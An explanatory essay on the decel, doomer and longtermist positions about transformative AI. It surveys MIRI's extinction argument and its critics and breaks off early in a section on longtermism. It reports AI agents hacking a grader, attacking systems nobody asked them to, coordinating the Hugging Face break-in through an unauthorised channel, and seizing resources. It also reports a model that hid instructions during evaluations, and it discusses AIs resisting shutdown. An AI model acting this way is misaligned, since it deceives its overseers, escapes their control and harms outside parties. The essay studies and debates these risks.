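# The decel, doomer and longtermist positions on transformative AI: urgency and proposed response

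## What do "decel", "doomer" and "longtermist" mean?

"Decel", "doomer" and "longtermist" are labels from the debate over how to respond to very powerful artificial intelligence. A decel wants AI development to slow down. A doomer thinks extinction from AI is likely, or at least quite possible, if development continues on its present course. A longtermist holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Commentators often group all three together and contrast them with accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

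In 2026 the heads of two of the largest AI companies backed a slowdown in AI development, an idea that accelerationists had mocked for years. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called on AI firms to slow down. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that his call came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation.

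### The basic vocabulary

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the AI's effects but not its abilities. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a concrete system he calls "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such a system might be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task.

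Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a case of misalignment in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

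AI may quickly become more capable through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration of the whole field to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Even if nobody died, a permanent tyranny would count, and so would a world controlled by AI systems that disregard what humans want.

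P(doom) is a half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people count only the death of everyone, while others count any permanent AI takeover, so two people with identical expectations could report very different numbers. The estimate also depends on an unstated assumption about what humanity does in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Most doomers could agree with him, because they are forecasting where the world's current course leads and they want that course to change.

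### Decel, and the movement that coined the insult

"Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters use it for their opponents. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced e/acc in May 2022, and Forbes later revealed him to be Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put much of its effort into AI safety. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Verdon and his fellow founders thought that fear of the future had paralysed the technology industry and would stop it from producing anything of much use. They wanted people to build, with more ideas, growth and competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among those who took an interest.

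Accelerationism goes back to French philosophers of the 1970s, and to later academics who wanted to intensify the forces of capitalism until society changed radically. Tech Policy Press' *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* traces the e/acc accounts on Twitter back to the writers Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, both hostile to liberal democracy. Ordinary e/acc supporters may not have absorbed much of that philosophy. In an informal poll of the movement, respondents split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon admitted that his founding announcement was partly a joke.

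e/acc's founders used "decelerationist" for anyone with a passive, overly cautious attitude to the future. In The New Atlantis's account, their typical example was a comfortable employee of a big technology company who chased promotions when he could have been making history. The attitude showed most clearly in AI but was not limited to it. The founders did not object to making AI safe in the engineering sense. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, called reliability engineering "valuable work" and said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". He objected to letting fear guide innovation and to people who would use that fear to take charge.

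The word soon narrowed. In July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined a "decel" as a person who expects the speed of progress in AI and other new technologies to cause serious problems, and who therefore wants that progress "deliberately slowed down". This definition combines a forecast with a policy, but a person who thinks serious harm is unlikely might still want slower development if the harm would be bad enough. The policy alone makes a more useful definition because all decels share it.

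Cambridge Dictionary illustrated "decel" with a November 2023 passage from the news site TechCrunch that gave Elon Musk as an example. That March, Musk had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, in circulation by December 2025, applied the insult to Donald Trump. Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, which now placed Musk among the accelerationists, summarised the charge that Trump had set off a brain drain and imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies. By then, "decel" had become a word for anyone who gets in technology's way, even for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

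The joke about Trump stung because accelerationists had backed him. Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, blaming regulation for stagnation and naming Beff Jezos a patron saint of the cause. In July 2024 he and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained why they were backing Trump, whose platform promised to repeal the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Horowitz said Trump's view was "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", meaning win against China. By June 2026 Mike Masnick was arguing in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that Trump was shutting AI down, and that the two investors had wanted access and power all along. Masnick is hostile to the investors, but other accounts also described the alliance as in trouble. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes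 The Washington Post on the November elections, in which Democrats won across the country, helped in part by public anger over data centres and fear of AI. Some technology leaders were by then planning a sharp change of strategy.

### Doomer

"Doomer" has no such documented origin. Accelerationists use it for almost anyone who brings up extinction. People who work on AI safety tend to reserve it for those who think humanity is almost certainly doomed unless it changes course, with a P(doom) above 95% or even 99%. The best known of these is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. He expects that a superintelligence built with methods similar to today's would pursue its own goals and leave no humans alive.

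Many researchers fall between Yudkowsky and the people who dismiss the danger. Their estimates of the risk of extinction range from under 1% to well over 50%, and most dislike the label "doomer". Those at the lower end think extinction is plausible enough to act on, even if it is unlikely. Similarly, a pilot would refuse to fly an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing without believing that a crash was likely. Calling people with this view doomers stretches the word, but the usage is common, so when the word comes up in an argument, it helps to ask what probability the person being described would give.

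Amodei uses the word in another sense. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable ("both a false and self-fulfilling belief") and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He associates such thinking with the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, who he says used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 and 2026 politicians were thinking far more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although Amodei believes the real danger had come considerably closer.

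Some safety researchers who share many of Amodei's worries objected to this passage. They said that a high estimate of the chance that AI takes over can rest on sober argument, and that Amodei's phrase "quasi-religious" dismisses it along with social-media sensationalism. They have a point, because describing how someone reasons doesn't settle whether extinction is likely. Amodei himself complains that Anthropic has been accused of "doomerism" for its warnings and its support for regulation.

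### Longtermist

Longtermists, by contrast, picked their own name. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in 2017, after discussions led by fellow philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith about what to call people who wanted the long-run future to go well. The usual phrase had been something like "people interested in existential risk reduction", which MacAskill found clumsy. He also thought it conflated separate ideas. People who believe that extinction is a serious danger this century have reason enough to prevent it for the sake of those already alive. Concern for the distant future can also lead to work on other problems, such as the values or political institutions that a future society could get stuck with.

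MacAskill first defined longtermism as the view that the value of our actions depends most on their effects on the very long-run future. He later called that view "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for a milder claim, that making the far future go better is *one* of the most important moral tasks people face today. His model was environmentalism, since environmentalists treat the environment as important without insisting that it always comes first. He wanted the term to be compatible with any factual view about how best to improve the future, so longtermism by itself implies nothing about how dangerous AI is.

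Longtermists have been moving away from the doomers' main concern. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that they used to concentrate on events that would kill everyone, and now more often worry about dangers such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power.

MacAskill's reply to her shows how much a longtermist can disagree with Yudkowsky. If AI does disempower humanity, he puts the chance that the species survives past 2100 at more than 50%, and "maybe" at 80% or more. At the higher figure, the chance of extinction by this route would be at most 20% even if an AI takeover were certain. He argues that present civilisation uses only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so AI systems that had taken over could keep some humans alive with a tiny share of them. Only a few of the systems would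 need a slight motive to do so, such as nostalgia, a promise to keep or a wish to study humans. Another commenter answered that there are compelling arguments for extinction as the most likely result of disempowerment, and MacAskill's case does depend on at least some AIs having such a motive. Although he thinks humans would probably survive a takeover, he also thinks it more likely than not that something will happen by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, and for him the issue is who, or what, will guide the future.

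### A policy, a forecast and a view of what matters

"Decel" refers to a policy, "doomer" to a forecast and "longtermist" to a view of what matters. A person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the others, as a few people's views show. Amodei appears twice because he changed his mind about the policy.

| Person | Policy: what should happen to AI development? | Forecast: how likely is extinction from AI? | Value: whose future carries the argument? |
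|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Halt it | Nearly certain on the present course | People alive now are enough, since they would die too |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Continue; a pause made little sense | Serious enough to be a global priority | Mostly people who stand to gain or lose soon |
| Dario Amodei, 2026 | Slow it, without a stop or pause | Serious, though good choices can make it very small | Mostly people who stand to gain or lose soon |
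| William MacAskill | Guard against human power grabs as well as AI takeover | Survival likely even after an AI takeover | The far future |
| Matthew Adelstein | Fund far more alignment research; agree treaties | "Maybe 1 or 2%" | The far future, along with everyone now alive |

Adelstein, a blogger sympathetic to longtermism, says in *AI Might Kill Everyone* that his low P(doom) often makes him "outrageously optimistic" among his friends in effective altruism. He still wants alignment research to take up a sizeable part of the US federal budget, and thinks the case for doing much more holds whether P(doom) is 1% or 60%. One of his readers put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. At that level, the case would depend very heavily on how much the future is worth.

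Other combinations exist. The economist Tyler Cowen combines a longtermist outlook with an accelerationist policy because he thinks faster economic and technological progress is among the best ways to improve the long-run future. Some people who take the danger of AI very seriously want research to continue because they believe only more advanced systems will provide the tools to align later ones. A voter who is angry about a data centre may want AI slowed without having thought about extinction.

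The answers are logically independent but related in practice. A person whose P(doom) rises from 1% to 50% will usually want stronger measures. Amodei's change, though, had little to do with a new estimate of the odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he explains that a delay in 2023 would have achieved nothing, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 worth studying, so he now wants time to study them.

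People who disagreed about nearly all of this had already signed a one-sentence statement together. The *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of its release. The signatories included Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI; and Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several researchers at Chinese institutions. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, but none from Meta.

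So many people could sign the sentence because it contains no probability, date or proposed measure, and does not specify whether extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it would kill or for the generations who would never be born. Bengio, who had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause two months earlier, and Amodei, who saw little sense in a pause, could both sign it. Its organisers wanted to make the severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went a little further and asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Three years later, the signatories still had not agreed on what that effort should consist of.

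## Why do doomers expect AI to cause human extinction?

The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that AI might cause human extinction, but the one-sentence statement doesn't explain how. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) outlines an explanation in *The Problem* (2025). Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the same argument at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

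The book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as Yudkowsky writes in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *“If anyone builds it, everyone dies,” researchers warn*. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains in his *Book Review* that MIRI is deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is sick of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one. Yudkowsky had sounded more resigned in April 2022, when he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". His reason, quoted in Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, was that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". By 2025 MIRI was arguing that governments could still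 prevent the catastrophe by halting development.

The argument has five premises: AI progress will not stop at human level; a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently; present methods will give it the wrong goals; a superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone; and its makers will not get a second try. The conclusion depends on all five, so refuting any one would defeat the argument. Most objections only make a premise less likely, which lowers the risk without removing it.

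### AI will not stop at human level

MIRI draws part of its evidence from narrow tasks that computers have already mastered. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to progress from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game, studied no human matches and was better than any human player within three days. MIRI sees no reason why AI should stop at human level in science or engineering when it passed that level so quickly in Go.

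Machines also have hardware advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes this premise. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most doomer scenarios are preposterous. He objects that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, to clever people and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

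Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will stop at or just below human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to be correlated. Psychologists have found a general factor of mental ability in people, rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

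Alexander also brought up Pinker's record on predicting AI progress. In a 2022 debate the psychologist Gary Marcus noted that the AI models of the time couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone had put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but Pinker did not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander writes that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

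Alexander makes the stronger case on whether AI will pass human ability, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a proof requires no laboratory, so success there is weak evidence of how fast AI could learn biology or politics. MIRI accepts that a civilisation that thought 10,000 times faster than ours could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is 100 times faster would not make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But it expects a superintelligence to avoid much of the delay by planning carefully and running simulations, as the designers of space probes do. The need for experiments could therefore give people more time between the first superhuman AI and one powerful enough to defeat them, but it would not keep AI at human level.

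### A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean that a system keeps changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, which it can do without feelings or desires. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which plays to win whatever its opponent does. If the opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish immediately switches to another.

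MIRI argues that any long and difficult project requires flexible methods and a fixed aim. People running a large engineering project, for example, meet one unexpected obstacle after another and have to keep going. Companies want AI that can do such work, so they train it to persist. MIRI noticed this trend in OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which planned further ahead than its predecessors and gave up less easily.

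The danger is that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or replacing its goal, since in either case it would no longer work towards the original goal. It would also have a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, which help with nearly everything. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence.

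In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker objected that such reasoning confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, he argued, and it doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. MIRI can accept this, because its argument requires only that a system have a goal that power would help it achieve. Pinker's objection would matter more if companies planned to build highly intelligent systems that answered questions without pursuing goals, but they are building agents that pursue goals.

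Amodei makes a more damaging objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the argument assumes that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal in a clean, calculating way. Anthropic's researchers have found the models they study to be much messier. A model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text it learns from, and later training seems mostly to select among those characters. If that continues, a superintelligence might resemble a person with many attachments and inhibitions more than the chess engine Stockfish, and it would be far from certain to seize control just because it had goals.

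Amodei does not think this removes the danger. AI models develop many strange behaviours that nobody intended, and some of those could be persistent, coherent and destructive. For example, a model might learn from science fiction how AI systems rebel and then act the same way. He therefore treats the danger as a serious possibility rather than a near-certainty. MIRI would answer that the messiness is temporary, because AI will have to become more single-minded as companies train it to complete longer and harder tasks. Studying present models alone can't settle the disagreement. Highly capable people pursue long projects without giving up everything else they care about, so persistence at work doesn't obviously require a single overriding goal. But companies select AI for finishing tasks much more strongly than any employer can select people.

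### Its goals will be the wrong ones

Engineers build a modern AI by writing a learning algorithm, which adjusts an enormous number of values inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well. They don't write goals into the system directly. MIRI describes such systems as "grown", and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who compares designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. The resulting system works, but the engineers can't inspect it to find out what its goals are.

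Researchers divide this problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt whatever goal is chosen. MIRI considers both problems unsolved and regards inner alignment as the more fundamental one.

MIRI's main analogy for AI training is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but people did not end up caring about that. Instead they came to like, among many other things, sweet and fatty food, whose taste used to be a reliable sign of good nutrition. Then people invented junk food, and the taste that had kept their ancestors healthy began to harm them. MIRI expects training to give AI similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted. These goals would match the developers' wishes during training, but would conflict with them once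 the AI became clever enough to find new ways of satisfying its goals, as people did with junk food.

MIRI thinks human feedback doesn't fix this because it rewards behaviour, and an AI can behave well without caring about people, just as a tiger can learn not to eat people without caring whether they live. Feedback also depends on people being able to judge the AI's work. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that humans won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its techniques would not carry over to superintelligence. It set up a team to find new techniques and disbanded it ten months later.

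Pinker's favourite target is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including human bodies, into them. In *Enlightenment Now* he found it absurd that a system could be brilliant enough to take over the world and too stupid to understand what its makers meant. This doesn't answer MIRI's argument, for two reasons. A superintelligence could understand what people meant and still not care, just as people who use contraception understand what sex evolved for. MIRI also thinks developers have no way to make an AI adopt the goal they choose, so it doesn't expect a badly worded goal to be the cause of disaster.

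A better objection is that machine learning may be good at capturing human values. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds that small errors in an AI's values need not be fatal. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look human, yet image generators learned to produce convincing faces from examples. Perhaps a model that has read most of what people have written can learn what they value equally well. MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. That is true, but the models of 2026 also do roughly what users ask most of the time, which is some evidence that training can produce roughly the right aims. This evidence makes the premise less likely but can't refute it, because nearly all of it comes from situations in which a model had little to gain by behaving badly.

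### The wrong goals will be lethal

MIRI gives several reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people even if it didn't hate them. People need air, water, food and sunlight, which contain matter and energy that would be useful for almost any goal. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would make them a threat worth eliminating. Even if they posed no threat, they might die as a side effect. Machinery that copied itself fast enough could give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months.

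MIRI argues that a superintelligence could win a conflict with humanity. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, doing about 200 years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI compares a fight against such an AI to one between an 11th-century army and a modern one. It doesn't claim to know what weapons the AI would use, but thinks the outcome is predictable, just as a beginner can predict losing to the chess engine Stockfish without predicting its moves.

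Pinker distrusts stories of this kind. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. Each detail makes such a story less likely, since all of them would have to come true. MIRI's argument depends instead on many possible routes leading to the same end, and it compares possible AI goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. The argument relies heavily on this comparison, although nobody has measured the odds. Companies train their AI on human writing and select for helpfulness rather than drawing its goals at random from all possible goals, and nobody knows how much that improves the odds.

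Some economists and commentators hope that AI would keep humans around as trading partners. They rely on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make either 1,000 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make either one chip or one meal. The AI gives up ten chips for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI has some use for meals, both gain when it makes only chips and trades the person, say, five chips for each meal.

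MIRI replies that the law of comparative advantage only covers parties who choose between trading and not trading. A strong party can also take what the weak one has. The person in the example needs land to grow food, and if the AI could make more chips by covering that land with solar panels, taking it would be more profitable than trade. MIRI notes that people stopped "trading" with horses after they invented the car, and many surplus horses were turned into glue. The reply convincingly shows only that comparative advantage doesn't protect humans from a system that can overpower them and doesn't care about them.

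MacAskill objects that an AI that cared about humans even a little could keep some of them alive with a tiny share of its resources. *The Problem* does not rule out this kind of case. In its example, horses now live or die by how much people care about them, and many people do care. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which breaks the doomers' case into smaller claims, shows that the case requires a wide variety of goals to lead an AI to kill everyone when it gets the chance, not just to seek power. MacAskill's objection lowers the probability of extinction, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't change the probability of a takeover. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives loss of control as the book's default outcome. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if some humans survived.

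### Nobody gets a second try

Engineers normally make new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI thinks this works for AI only while the AI is too weak to take over. It expects that a company will eventually run a system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and that alignment will have to work the first time this happens. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

Earlier tests may not help much, because the test situation differs from the real one. MIRI compares them to judging whether a politician would abuse power by watching him play a board game when he knows he has an audience. A system that shared its makers' goals and one that was waiting for a better opportunity would both behave well in a test. Punishing suspicious reasoning in training might only teach a system to hide it. MIRI mentions an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which a model given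 secret instructions in training hid them during evaluations and calculated, though not very competently, when it should lie.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test this premise. They are responding to doomers who accuse their company, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world. If bad behaviour proves that AI is dangerous and good behaviour proves that it is biding its time, no observation could reassure a doomer. One reader answered that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had foreseen this demand years ago. The reader is right that an argument can be sound before anyone has tested it. But observations can support a theory only to the extent that they could also count against it, and doomers do cite observations that suit them.

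Others object that the change from weak to dangerous AI will be gradual. Developers would then first meet deception and power-seeking in systems that were bad at both, and could practise dealing with them. Amodei's case for studying the models of 2026 depends on this. MIRI answers that many of the problems don't arise below a certain level of ability, and that early failures may look so clumsy that people dismiss them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* argued that the overconfident people are those who expect a convenient period in which AI is strong enough to help with alignment and too weak to be dangerous, rather than MIRI.

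Gradual progress would lower the risk to the extent that researchers can learn about strong systems by studying weak ones. It can't remove the risk, since there will still be a first system that could defeat humanity. It also doesn't help if companies learn what is wrong but carry on because a competitor would otherwise overtake them.

Small doubts about each premise add up. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do nothing. For five premises to yield 90%, each must be about 98% likely given the ones before it, because 0.98 to the fifth power is about 0.90. If each is 80% likely, the result is 33%. Alexander, who broadly accepts the argument, has given estimates between 20% and 33%. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and consider extinction a serious risk, yet still disagree strongly with Yudkowsky about how likely it is.

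### What the Hugging Face incident added

In the summer of 2026, agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident gave both sides something new to argue about, and it involved the kind of swarm that worries Amodei. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated a hack over several days through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. It also reports the researchers'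 warning that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI at first saw the break-in mainly as a security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and chiefly to a very capable research model that the company had not released. OpenAI proposed to address this tendency through better training, supervision and infrastructure.

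The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed AI risk for years, thinks OpenAI is treating an extraordinary problem as an ordinary one. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complained that the company's report included almost none of the models' written reasoning. The outside investigation alarmed him much more. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he called the events "exactly what has been predicted" and said readers would have dismissed them as too obvious in fiction. Cotra, speaking for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one the world will get.

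*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In that year, it reports, agents learned to automate programming tasks that take hours, and Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. By its account, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, were active online on a large scale in June and were attacking other companies by July. The swarms cheated on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. An Anthropic model manipulated people in a similar incident. The public did not hear about the OpenAI agents until the end of July, and learned only in August how serious the incident had been.

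These events are good evidence that capable agents will pursue a goal past the limits their makers intended, and gather resources along the way, without being asked to. They also weaken the reassuring version of Amodei's objection, because thousands of those models worked together on a project that their developer would have forbidden, whatever mixture of motives they had. The events give much less support to the premise that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since the agents were trying to do well on their tasks and the damage was small.

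A sceptic can add that the agents left a long written record and that humans found it, shut the swarm down and learned from the experience. A doomer would see an early, incompetent version of a dangerous behaviour, and further training might remove only the visible part. The two sides disagree about whether a model that cheats to pass a test is showing the same tendency that would lead a stronger one to take over. Future models could provide some evidence: doomers should become less worried if OpenAI's fixes work and more capable agents leave other people's computers alone even when they could break in unnoticed, while sceptics should become more worried if the behaviour returns in a form that is harder to detect.

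### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as discrimination by automated systems or the loss of jobs. The dispute became bitter after the March 2023 pause letter, which drew over 30,000 signatures and strong criticism from people working on AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) observed that two camps were forming, one concerned with AI's existing effects on society and the other with the possible future risks of powerful AI, and that membership was becoming a matter of identity. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, made the distraction argument in 2025, and the news site The Intercept did so in 2026. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the destruction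 of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed.

None of this is evidence against any of the five premises, because a company could promote the idea of extinction for selfish reasons and the idea could still be correct. But if the charge were true, warnings about extinction would have a downside even for people who find them plausible.

The suspicion that AI companies invented the fear of extinction for their own benefit combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the claim about motives by pointing out that AI experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation, 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Several of the company leaders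 who now warn about extinction also did so before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry to promote. It is therefore hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. They may still benefit from it, for example if lawmakers come to see them as the only people responsible enough to build the technology.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about effects in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how worried they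 were about various dangers.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, so the doomers' message hardly dominated the public's view of AI.

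This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, that ordinary people can hold only one fear about AI at a time. The samples were large, and the headlines were assigned at random, so they caused the differences between groups. But participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas people outside the study have heard about AI and extinction for years. More importantly, people can say they are worried about two things without having to choose between them, while funders and legislators have limited money and time. A foundation can't give the same million dollars to both alignment research and a study of biased hiring software, and a parliamentary committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has fewer weeks for anything else. To find out whether extinction warnings have displaced this kind of work on present harms, someone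 would have to follow grants, committee hearings and bills over several years and compare them with what funders and legislators would otherwise have done.

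## Why do longtermists give future lives so much weight?

Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that our actions can change whether they exist and how well they live. When a foundation has to choose between projects such as alignment research and a study of biased hiring software, longtermist calculations therefore usually favor preventing an existential catastrophe by an enormous margin.

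Doomers don't need this argument, but it matters a lot to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. If AI had only a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation, a government that considered only its present citizens might reasonably prioritise cancer over AI, while a longtermist would probably still rank AI among the top priorities.

### Future people count, and there could be very many of them

Most people accept that future people matter at least somewhat. An engineer who buries nuclear waste has to consider the safety of anyone who might dig it up in a thousand years, even though those people haven't been born yet. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, observe that familiar appeals to think long-term about climate change or poverty usually mean planning on a scale of decades or so. Longtermists extend the same concern to thousands or millions of years.

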